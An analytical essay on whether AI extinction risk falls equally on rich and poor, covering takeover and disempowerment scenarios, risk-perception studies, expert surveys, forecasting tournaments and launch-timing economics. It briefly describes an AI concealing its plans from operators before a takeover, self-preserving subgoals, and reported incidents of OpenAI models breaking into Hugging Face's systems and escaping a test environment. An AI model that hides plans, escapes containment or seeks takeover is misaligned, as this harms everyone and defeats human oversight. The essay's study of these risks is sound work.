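In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that secretly builds microscopic weapons and then kills everyone on Earth within the same second. A capable system trying to kill everyone would have a reason to do it all at once, because killing people one region at a time would give the remaining regions a chance to fight back. In this scenario everyone is equally exposed, since even people with bunkers wouldn't know they needed to be in them.

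Even so, before that second the AI has to acquire equipment and hide its plans from the people who run it. Engineers might catch it then, as Hugging Face's engineers did when OpenAI's models broke into the company's systems. But they would catch it because of their jobs, and the poor would have no earlier experience of the weapon than the rich.

Many people who think an AI takeover is possible do not expect it to kill everyone. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. These estimates imply that most people would survive about half of takeovers, and that at least some people would survive an even larger share, since a takeover that kills most people need not kill everyone. He argues that an AI with vast resources would need almost none of them to keep humans alive, so it would have to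 care about us only very slightly. Soares, among others, replies that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might well satisfy that preference with something we would not recognise as a good life, or as us.

The dispute matters because a takeover might not treat all its survivors alike. Such a takeover would have more in common with the conquests that Indigenous peoples have lived through than with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which everyone dies in the same second. An AI might spare people who were useful to it or who lived far from where it wanted to build. We have no good way of telling whether those people would be rich or poor, and it would be a mistake to assume that people who are better off today would also fare better in a takeover.

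Gradual disempowerment has no such moment. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the idea in a 2025 paper, start from the fact that economies, states and cultures have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This need gives ordinary people some influence even where nobody cares about their welfare, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, people are no longer needed and lose that influence. The effects also spread between areas. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their money to lobby for laws that suit AI, which make it easier to replace more workers.

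People who have little except their labour would lose influence first. A content moderator in Nairobi would feel the loss when software took over the sorting of violent images, and an engineer in San Francisco would feel it when her company automated research. Meanwhile, a shareholder could feel more powerful than ever for years.

Kulveit and colleagues think that humanity as a whole would eventually and permanently lose its influence. Shareholders could lose theirs because competition forces them to let AI systems run their companies, until they own everything on paper but understand none of it. But a small group could also keep control of the AI systems and no longer need anyone else. Most people would then be in much the same position as under full disempowerment, while a few hundred would be in the best position anyone has ever had. Someone at the bottom might find it very hard to tell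 which was happening.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a third path, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock that it would once have survived brings it down. She calls these risks "accumulative", as opposed to "decisive" risks such as a sudden takeover. The harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, none of which threatens humanity by itself. For example, a cyberattack that cuts off a country's power could do far more damage after people have stopped believing official announcements and half the workforce has lost its income.

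On this path the early victims are the people whom critics of the AI safety field already worry about, such as women humiliated by fake sexual images. Kasirzadeh's account gives those critics a reason to take existential risk seriously, and people worried about extinction a reason to take present harms seriously. It doesn't show that the harms will add up as she fears. Societies recover and adapt, and a country that has been through one bad cyberattack may be better prepared for the next. If a collapse did come, it would probably leave survivors in some places and not in others, more like the nuclear famine than Yudkowsky's scenario.

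### When early victims can warn the rest

Even if some group does suffer first, its exposure doesn't automatically lead to knowledge. Exposure is only one of the four relations people can have to a danger. Miners used to take canaries underground because carbon monoxide affects a small bird sooner than it affects a person. A canary's collapse was a useful warning only because the same gas would kill the miners and they still had a few minutes to get out.

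Early victims of a catastrophe can help the rest of us on the same two conditions. Their harm has to share a cause with the final harm, and there has to be enough time:

time from first harm to point of no return > time to identify the cause + time to act

Suppose it takes a year to trace an early harm to its cause and two more to pass and enforce a law. If the point of no return is fifteen years away, there are twelve years to spare. If it is three weeks away, the early victims can't save anyone, however well they understand what happened to them. The figures are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values.

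The 1918 influenza met both conditions, but people still failed to use the warning. A fairly mild wave spread in the spring, months before the autumn wave that caused most of the deaths. The early patients had a form of the same disease, but their illness gave little idea of how bad the later one would be. Wartime censors in several countries also kept news of it out of the papers. People therefore cannot judge how large the final harm will be from a shared cause alone.

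Victims may also know exactly how they were harmed without knowing why. Chakrabarty wrote in 2009 that "we experience specific effects of the crisis but not the whole phenomenon". A farmer whose well has run dry knows more than any climatologist about what the drought has done to her farm, but she needs a climatologist to tell her whether the next ten years will be the same. The climatologist may in turn depend on the farmer's report of the dry well. Scientists worked out the danger of nuclear winter in the early 1980s from what they knew about smoke and sunlight, without any victims to learn from.

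A sudden AI takeover, like nuclear winter, would strike everyone at about the same time, so no group could learn about it by suffering from it earlier. Some people will have suffered from AI in other ways by then, but those harms mostly have other causes. A woman whose classmate used an app to make a fake sexual image of her was harmed by a person whose tool did what he asked. Her experience is very little evidence of whether a future system would pursue aims that nobody gave it. The universality argument's conclusion about disadvantage is therefore roughly right for a sudden takeover, but its reasoning is partly wrong. The speed of the catastrophe removes the benefit of early exposure, and a slower catastrophe that killed everyone just as surely might leave that benefit in place.

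Accumulating harms are a harder case to judge. Each early harm is part of the final one, which is an even closer link than a shared cause, and there may be decades to act. But each victim sees only one part, so the harms serve as a warning only if somebody puts the cases together. Someone who loses money to a voice-cloning scam learns that she can't trust the telephone any more, but she can't tell from that whether the power grid is also getting weaker.

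Early victims are most likely to know something useful if the catastrophe is gradual disempowerment. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the moderator loses her job because an institution no longer needs people, and everyone else will later lose influence for the same reason. She can also report things that employment figures don't show, such as whether managers stopped answering complaints before or after the layoffs. Her evidence is still ambiguous. Weavers and telephone operators also lost their work to machines, but humanity kept control of its future because people found other work that employers needed them to do. Telling the two kinds of change apart requires knowing whether new work is appearing, and she is not much better placed to know that than an economist.

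She also has less time than other people. She can make her employer listen by refusing to work, but only while the company needs her work. After that, she may understand the process better than anyone and have no way to slow it down. The engineer will still have some leverage then, and will have had less reason to think about how she might lose it.

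## Whether risk estimates follow social position, and what that would show

If social position affects how people judge dangers, a moderator in Nairobi and an engineer in San Francisco will tend to give different estimates of the same danger. Psychologists have found many differences of this kind, mostly by asking Americans about hazards like pesticides and nuclear waste. There is less evidence about AI. In both cases, showing that two groups disagree is much easier than showing which is right.

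### The white male effect

In the winter of 1992–93, interviewers telephoned 1,512 Americans and asked them to rate the health risk of 25 hazards on a four-point scale from "almost no" risk to "high" risk. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports that white men gave lower ratings than everyone else. White men and white women differed significantly on all 25 hazards, and white and nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly only on stress.

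Dozens of earlier studies had found that men worry less about risks than women, and some researchers had attributed this to biology or to women's role in raising children. Those explanations looked much weaker once research found almost no gap between the sexes among people who weren't white.

Many of the white men were as worried as anyone else. When Flynn and colleagues removed the calmest white men one by one, they had to remove 246 of the 616 before the rest had the same average as everyone else. This shows less than it seems to, because removing the lowest scorers from any group with a low average will eventually raise it to the general level. The characteristics of the 246 are more informative. About 43% had a degree, compared with 26% of the other respondents, and they were richer and more conservative. Nearly half trusted government and industry to manage the risks of technology,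 compared with 31% of the others. Half opposed letting local residents close a nuclear plant that the residents thought was badly run, compared with a quarter of the others.

A second national survey, of 1,204 people in 1997–98, confirmed the pattern. Its interviewers called more Black, Hispanic and Asian households, because the earlier survey had reached only a little over 200 people who weren't white. Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) reported in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* that white men gave the lowest risk ratings for 18 of the 19 hazards, all except cars. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2003) analysed the same survey in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* and noticed that nonwhite women also stood out, because they gave higher ratings than most other people.

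### Vulnerability, trust and worldview

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may worry less because they run many of the technologies in question and profit from them. Other people have less power over technology, gain less from it and are more vulnerable when it goes wrong. Income, education and political views could not account for the difference in worry, but the survey did not let the researchers properly test whether power explains it.

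Satterfield and colleagues tested part of it. They measured vulnerability with six questions about things like health, medical care and whether people often felt discriminated against. They used four more to measure whether people thought minority communities bore more than their share of pollution. Once they took both measures into account, the link between race and perceived risk shrank by more than half (the standardised coefficient fell from 0.22 to 0.10). The link with gender fell only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.24. White men who scored high on both measures rated risks much as everyone else did, although there were only 34 of them.

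So feeling vulnerable explains much of the racial difference but very little of the difference between men and women. This supports standpoint theory only if vulnerable people have learned something that others haven't. In some cases they probably have. In the first survey, about 45% of white respondents and about 65% of nonwhite respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived. Both groups may have been right, because they often lived in different places. In the second survey, people who often felt discriminated against differed most from others on hazards that some of them may have known first-hand, such as stored nuclear waste, chemical plants and lead paint.

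But the second survey also asked about asteroids, which come much closer than lead paint to threatening everyone equally. Most people rated the risk low, and white men rated it lowest. People who often felt discriminated against rated it higher than others did, though discrimination doesn't teach people about asteroids' orbits. Perhaps they doubted, reasonably, that the authorities would help people like them after an impact. A simpler explanation is that people who feel vulnerable rate most dangers higher, including ones their experience has taught them nothing about. In that case, if the moderator gave a high estimate of extinction risk from AI, it might be better evidence of how secure she feels than of how dangerous AI is.

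Trust is the second explanation, and it is harder to assess. The white men who were calm about risks in the 1992–93 survey trusted the people in charge. In the later survey, according to Satterfield and colleagues, white men had limited trust in institutions and preferred to manage risks themselves. Trust can also be sensible, because someone whom institutions have generally treated well has evidence that they work, at least for people like him.

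*Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) offers a third explanation, that people accept or dismiss claims of danger in whatever way protects the groups and roles they identify with. A man who owes his standing to industry, for example, has a motive to deny that industry poisons people. In the paper's study of 1,800 people, race and gender affected perceived risk only in combination with worldview. The effect came from white men who were both hierarchical (they thought rank and role should determine who gets what) and individualistic (they expected people to fend for themselves).

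*Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2005), an earlier draft, also explains why some rival accounts fail. Lack of scientific knowledge can't be the reason women worry more, since the difference exists even among scientists who specialise in assessing risks. Nor can caring for children explain why Black men worry about as much as women do. The draft also mentions a study in which Taiwanese-American men rated health and technology risks about as low as white men did, which counts against the view that the effect is about being white.

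On this account, people who worry about a risk have motives too. Someone who dislikes big business, for example, has a motive to believe that its products are dangerous. The Cultural Cognition Project (2012), a research group to which Kahan belonged, pointed out that men seem more tolerant of risk only if the list of risks they are asked about leaves out what frightens them. Hierarchical and individualistic white men, for instance, tend to think that high taxes on business will harm society.

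Social position can still matter in Kahan's explanation, because it may help form people's worldviews. But his explanation makes it harder to interpret differences in risk estimates as a sign that one group knows more. If both the calm and the worried are defending their identities, neither group has earned special trust.

### What the public thinks about AI

Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Responses to the earlier poll differed sharply by income (Quinnipiac University, 2025). Among people in households with more than $200,000 a year, 60% expected more good than harm, while 59% of those in households with less than $50,000 expected more harm than good.

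The question was about people's own lives, so the rich and the poor could both be right, and their answers are weaker evidence than they seem that position affects how people judge AI. A partner in a law firm may gain from software that does her assistants' work, while the assistants may lose their jobs to it. But two people who give different estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100 can't both be right merely because they lead different lives.

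The international surveys have the same limitation. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, a Pew Research Center study of 25 countries, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) asked people how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Women, older people, people with less education and those who used the internet less were especially likely to be concerned. Concern also varied by country, with about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece more concerned than excited. Brazil is much poorer than Australia, so national wealth can't fully explain the differences.

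The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take more interest in AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and asked more directly about the largest dangers. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that women and people on lower incomes were substantially more worried about AI's negative effects. Transformer described the women as more than twice as concerned as the men, and also reported that existential risk ranked last among AI concerns in every demographic group.

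*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every group. But a message can fail to mobilise people who believe it, and Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. They suggest that messages about existential risk do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

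If the message does fail with everyone, that slightly supports the universality argument, since no group stands out as the one that sees the danger. The support is only slight because what moves people to act is a poor guide to what they know. The message test also doesn't show who would estimate the risk best, because it didn't measure risk estimates.

### Occupation and self-selection

Among the public, well-off men tend to worry less about AI. Yet the small community that first warned of extinction consisted largely of well-off men, according to its critics. Both can be true, because a survey of thousands can easily miss a few hundred unusual people. But this pattern suggests that gender and income are poor guides to what specialists think, and that their occupations and reasons for choosing them may matter more.

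Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Both men have been professors at American universities, so their social positions can hardly explain such a gap. Opinions in the survey varied a good deal by occupation. The figures below are average answers on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

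| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These averages may not be representative. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and those who did may have replied because they were already interested in safety. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the respondents, about ten people, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme. Field also did not publish a breakdown by gender, race or nationality, so we can't tell from the survey whether a woman in the industry would answer differently from a man doing the same job.

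Field found that many experts didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of capable systems to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That is possible, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

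The experiment in the survey offers a little evidence on this. Field gave people one of four short passages to read, including one in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell explains why advanced AI might be hard to control. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. The passages took less than five minutes to read, so longer study could still change people's opinions.

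Self-selection can produce a large difference of opinion between occupations even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer science graduates think AI might kill everyone. Half of these 100 go into AI safety, along with 10 of the other 900. Of the 60 graduates in AI safety, 50 (83%) think AI might kill everyone, compared with 10% of all the graduates. An outsider might infer that working on safety had given them this view, but in this example all 50 held it before they joined.

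Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people in the AI safety community are unusually able to think about everyone's death without avoiding the subject. If so, its members are selected by temperament as well as by belief. That could make them better judges, since they can look at evidence that others avoid, or worse ones, since they may not notice how strange their conclusions have become.

A survey of people already in a field can't separate what they learned there from what they already believed when they joined. People who think houses are badly wired may be more likely to become electricians, but that doesn't make them wrong about the wiring. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to question the same people before they joined and again several years later. They would also need to follow those who left, because someone who studies the danger and stops believing in it may move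 to other work.

### Why debate may not close the gap

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held a tournament to test whether specialists and outsiders would agree more after sharing their evidence. For months, 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, exchanged arguments, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive explanations. The debates did little to bring the two groups together. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

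The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version, in which eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups disagreed less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at about 30% and the worried group put it at about 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly the world would change.

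These people compared kinds of expertise, not class or race. Their results are still relevant to social position because they show how long a disagreement can last among intelligent people who are trying to resolve it. A lasting disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is being stubborn.

Suppose that two groups start with different estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. One says 1% and the other 20%. They then see the same piece of evidence, and agree that it is four times likelier to appear if the danger is real than if it isn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells each group to multiply its odds by four:

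First group: 1/99 × 4 = 4/99, which is a probability of about 4%

Second group: 20/80 × 4 = 80/80, which is a probability of 50%

Both groups have followed the rule correctly and are more worried than before, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 46. One group now thinks the danger is as likely as not, while the other still thinks it will probably never happen.

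With more evidence, the two groups' estimates would eventually converge. After four independent pieces of equal strength, the first group would be at 72% and the second at 98%. But this requires them to keep agreeing about how much each piece of evidence counts, which again depends on trust. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, a worried person could say that AI systems were already escaping control. Someone with more faith in institutions could reply that engineers had contained the intrusion and the company had disclosed it, as one would hope. If the second person thinks such an incident is equally likely whether or not AI will kill everyone, she should not change her estimate.

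The starting points may also reflect evidence. If the moderator begins at 20% because she has seen several companies break their promises, she can tell the engineer about those cases, and the engineer can revise her own estimate. But if she begins there because most things frighten her, she has no evidence to share. People usually can't say how much of a first guess comes from evidence and how much from temperament, which is one reason debates like the institute's can go on for weeks without settling much.

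### Which group is right

The white male effect is compatible with white men underestimating risks, everyone else overestimating them, or both. Similarly, if two thermometers in the same room read 18 and 22 degrees, at least one must be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. In a later post, the Cultural Cognition Project lists the possibility that white men are simply "getting it right", although it prefers to explain the effect by worldviews. Asking how each group came to its opinion wouldn't settle the matter either, since people can reach true beliefs for bad reasons.

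With ordinary hazards, we can sometimes check whose risk estimates are more accurate. The 25 hazards in the first survey included drinking alcohol, which kills many people, and computer screens, which don't. White men were less likely than others to call either a high risk, though the difference was much larger for alcohol. Someone who rates every hazard low will do well on false alarms and badly on real dangers, and someone who rates every hazard high will do the reverse, though neither has any special insight. To show that a group judges risks better, we would have to find that its members are better at distinguishing real dangers from false alarms.

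That would be a fair test of epistemic privilege, but nobody can run it on extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives until 2100, someone who gave extinction by then a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.04. If humanity dies out, the second forecaster does better, with 0.64 against 0.98, but nobody is alive to compare the scores, so every comparison people can actually make favours the sceptic.

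Survival until 2100 would be only weak evidence that the sceptic had been right. Someone who put the risk of extinction by then at 20% still gave survival a probability of 80%. The sceptic, who put the risk at 1%, gave it a probability of 99%, which is only about 1.24 times as high.

We can instead test people on questions that are settled sooner. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked some of the shorter-term predictions from its tournament. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong, but both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. On the questions that could be scored, people who feared extinction more were no more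 accurate overall than people who feared it less.

Both worried specialists and sceptics can discount this result. A worried specialist can say that the surprises were mostly towards faster progress, so everyone should now be more afraid. A sceptic can reply that winning at mathematics is very different from killing everyone, and that predicting the first doesn't qualify anybody to predict the second. Both have a point, because questions about mathematics medals bear on how soon someone could build a dangerous system but are little help in judging whether a company would hold back or whether the system would turn against people.

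A more suitable test is available for the part of the risk that depends on companies. Researchers could ask moderators, engineers and investors to predict whether particular AI companies will, within a year, publish the safety reports they have promised, delay a release after a failed test, or answer a complaint from their workers, and then score the predictions when the year is over. If the moderators did better than the others, they would have shown some epistemic privilege about how companies behave. Someone would still have to argue that companies behave the same way when everyone's life is at stake, but that argument would start from a record of accuracy, which neither the moderators nor the engineers have now.

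### Better judgement without better judges

Even if the moderators did no better than the engineers, there could still be a good reason to put both on a panel that assesses the danger. Feminist philosophers often conflate two arguments for including disadvantaged people in research, which Jeong (2024) separates in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*. The epistemic advantage thesis, another name for the claim of epistemic privilege, is that being oppressed can make a person a better inquirer. The epistemic diversity thesis is that people from different backgrounds can form a better group even if none of them is a better inquirer than the others.

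Jeong describes two ways diversity could help. First, it spreads out people's biases. Everyone has some financial, political or personal reason to prefer certain conclusions, and if all the members of a group share the same reason, they may agree on something without good evidence. Second, the members of a mixed group have access to different facts and notice different assumptions. Jeong's example is the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who could explain things that had puzzled economists in Europe and the United States partly because he had collected data on Argentina.

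An example with invented figures shows how errors from different social positions can cancel out. Suppose AI companies break 40% of their safety promises. Engineers, whom the companies treat well, guess 20%, and moderators, whom the companies treat badly, guess 60%. Each group is wrong by 20 points, but the average of the two guesses is exactly right. Asking more engineers instead of the moderators would not have corrected the error if they also guessed 20%.

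If the true figure were 20%, though, adding the moderators would have made a correct estimate wrong. A mixed group does better only when its members' errors tend to cancel out. This is plausible for questions about companies, because the engineers have a motive to think well of their employers and the moderators have a grievance against theirs. It is much less plausible for the technical question of how a future AI system would behave, where the moderators' guesses might be wrong in no particular direction, or in the same direction as the engineers'.

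Jeong also distinguishes a strong version of epistemic advantage from a weak one. On the strong version, someone from an oppressed group would be better at investigating a whole field than someone from a dominant group with the same money, training and connections. The most popular argument for this is "double vision": people who have had to learn how the powerful see things can compare that view with their own and notice what the powerful have hidden. On the weak version, oppression makes people better at only some useful tasks within a field. Jeong thinks this makes the advantage trivial, and that the weak version should become part of the diversity thesis, as a description of what disadvantaged people can contribute to a group.

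"Trivial" seems too harsh. A mechanic's knowledge of brakes covers only a small part of road safety, but the other passengers would want to hear from the mechanic if the brakes were failing. But Jeong is right that the weak version doesn't justify preferring the moderator's overall estimate of extinction risk to the engineer's. It supports asking her about the parts of the problem she knows and combining her answers with other people's.

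The two theses would also lead to different panels. If oppression made people better judges of AI risk in general, the best panel would consist entirely of oppressed people, and adding engineers would make it worse. On the diversity thesis, a panel of only moderators would have the same weakness as a panel of only engineers. Jeong also points out that if an employer prefers disadvantaged candidates because they are supposedly better at the job, critics can demand a test of ability and hire whoever scores highest. That reply doesn't work against the diversity thesis, because the ten people with the highest scores might all make the same mistakes.

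Bringing different people together helps only if they talk to one another and the less powerful can disagree without being penalized. A moderator whose contract depends on the company may keep quiet in front of its engineers. Jeong notes an argument that people in mixed groups communicate better because they assume less about what the others already know. But some experiments have found that ethnically diverse groups make poorer use of their members' information.

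Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe how AI developers lose such information. Companies pay people to label examples of hate speech, for instance, and often settle disagreements by majority vote. If four labellers see nothing wrong with a comment and a fifth recognises a slur against her own community, the vote removes the opinion of the person most likely to know. Models trained on such labels have wrongly marked African American English as toxic and missed homophobic abuse. Averaging the labels instead keeps the minority opinion but reduces its influence.

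Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can be valuable even when a question has an objectively correct answer. They do not think every disagreement is useful, or that belonging to a marginalised group automatically gives someone that group's standpoint. For a panel on AI risk, this means choosing members for what they are likely to know as well as for the social groups they belong to. Fazelpour and Fleisher also recommend asking people for their reasons and recording disagreements when reporting results.

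This matters a great deal for estimates of extinction risk, which researchers often summarise with a median. If five panellists answer 1%, 1%, 1%, 20% and 20%, the median is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the last two had said 90%. A reader who sees only the median wouldn't know that two of the five were seriously worried. Those two may have seen something the others haven't, or they may tend to worry more in general, and the panel can find out which only by asking them for their reasons.

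## Whether an equal danger gives everyone an equal stake in the remedy

Suppose a panel of moderators and engineers agreed that launching a superintelligent AI next year would carry a 60% chance of killing everyone. They could still disagree about whether to launch it, even if none of them had made a mistake. Some would lose fifty years of life if the AI killed everyone, and others only a few. Any policy for preventing the launch would also burden some of them much more than others.

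### The same risk, different limits

The arithmetic is simplest if we count only a person's own years of life. Someone expects to live L more years without advanced AI, and H more years if advanced AI goes well and improves medicine. If it goes badly, which has probability p, she dies at once. Going ahead gives her (1 − p) × H years on average, so it lengthens her expected life whenever

p < 1 − L/H

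If H is 100, a woman with 10 years left gains by accepting any risk below 90%, while a woman with 50 years left should refuse any risk above 50%. At the panel's figure of 60%, a launch would give each of them 40 years on average, which is 30 more than the older woman expects now and 10 fewer than the younger woman expects.

The formula leaves out most of what people care about. It gives no weight to future generations, who would never be born, or to harm to others, although the older woman's gamble could kill the younger one against her will. It also treats a certain ten years as equal to a one-in-ten chance of a hundred, though most people would much rather have the certain ten. So we can use the formula to work out what would lengthen a person's expected life, but not what she should want or what anyone should let her do.

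In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does the same calculation with much bolder figures. He sets L at 40, roughly the gap between the world's life expectancy and its median age. He assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. The limit is then 97%. Bostrom counts only people already alive, and he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, since about 170,000 people die every day. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

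With such a long life to gain, the two women's limits are nearly the same, at 99.3% and 96.4%. They now disagree mainly about when to launch. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying of other causes. The wait that gives a person the longest expected life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. A person's yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/L before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, she should not wait. The figures below come from applying the formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

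| Years expected without advanced AI | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 40 | 9 years | 19% |
| 50 | 11 years | 15% |

Someone with ten years left has only about a one-in-three chance of living through the 11-year wait that would suit the younger woman.

Bostrom's more elaborate models often favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety once they can study the finished system. He concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable, secure people should. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore have a reason to hurry. This fits the complaint that extinction is a worry for the comfortable, but few of the critics who make that complaint would welcome an argument for hurrying.

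People often don't want what would lengthen their own lives. Bostrom notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer to wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström was 58 when he called the case for speed "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. If he expects to live another 25 years, Bostrom's simple formula implies he should accept a risk of up to 98%.

### When money is the prize

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in order to become richer. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. People should go on using the AI until

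yearly risk × value of a year of life = yearly growth

A year of life is worth roughly $250,000 to the average American, about six times the $40,000 or so they consume in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar improves their life less, while dying still means losing all of it. People should stop taking a 1% yearly risk when the multiple reaches 10.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, a standard assumption in economics, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never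 start, because 2% × 6 is 12%, more than the 10% growth they would get.

Longer life is a better reason than money to accept a risk of death. In a second model, Jones supposes that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With the more cautious utility function, the largest one-off risk worth taking then rises from about 5% to 29%.

Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people. Under the more cautious utility function, a year of life is worth 2.5 times yearly consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. If using the AI carries a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the average American should refuse to use it at all, but the poorer person should use it for a little over five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. This assumes that her income grows by 10% a year. If the AI's owners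 keep most of the gains and her income grows by less than 5%, she should refuse too. A moderator who expects AI to take her job and leave her poorer has no reason in this model to accept any risk. Poor people's supposed interest in developing AI quickly therefore depends on whether they will get a share of the gains.

Counting future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. In Jones's model, it drives that risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because later generations would live longer too. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, warn that an argument from future generations could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones (2025),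 in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, agrees about AI, and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of his scenarios even if future people count for nothing. Spending should divide people less than a launch date does, because a government can tax whoever is best able to pay, while the burdens of other remedies are harder to share.

### Slowing down

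In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow the development of the most capable AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but he would let the government block dangerous training and releases. He also suggests that a company that has trained a much more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

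Slowing AI development would gain office workers a few months' wages, but some sick people might die waiting for a cure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later.

A two-month delay would lead to at most about 10 million deaths, at Bostrom's rate of 170,000 a day, and that assumes superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. To save that many of the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.13 percentage points. Someone who cared only about living people could easily think that two months of safety research would do this. A ten-year slowdown would have to reduce the risk by about 8 points. Lifland wants many years of slowdown and thinks it is needed to make the risk very small, so he might accept that trade-off too. But most of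 the people who died waiting would be old or ill, while the people saved by the delay would mostly be young and healthy.

This conflict would be less sharp if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom notes that people could then wait much longer for a safe launch. A government that slowed AI down could therefore spend heavily on medical research for the people who would lose most by waiting.

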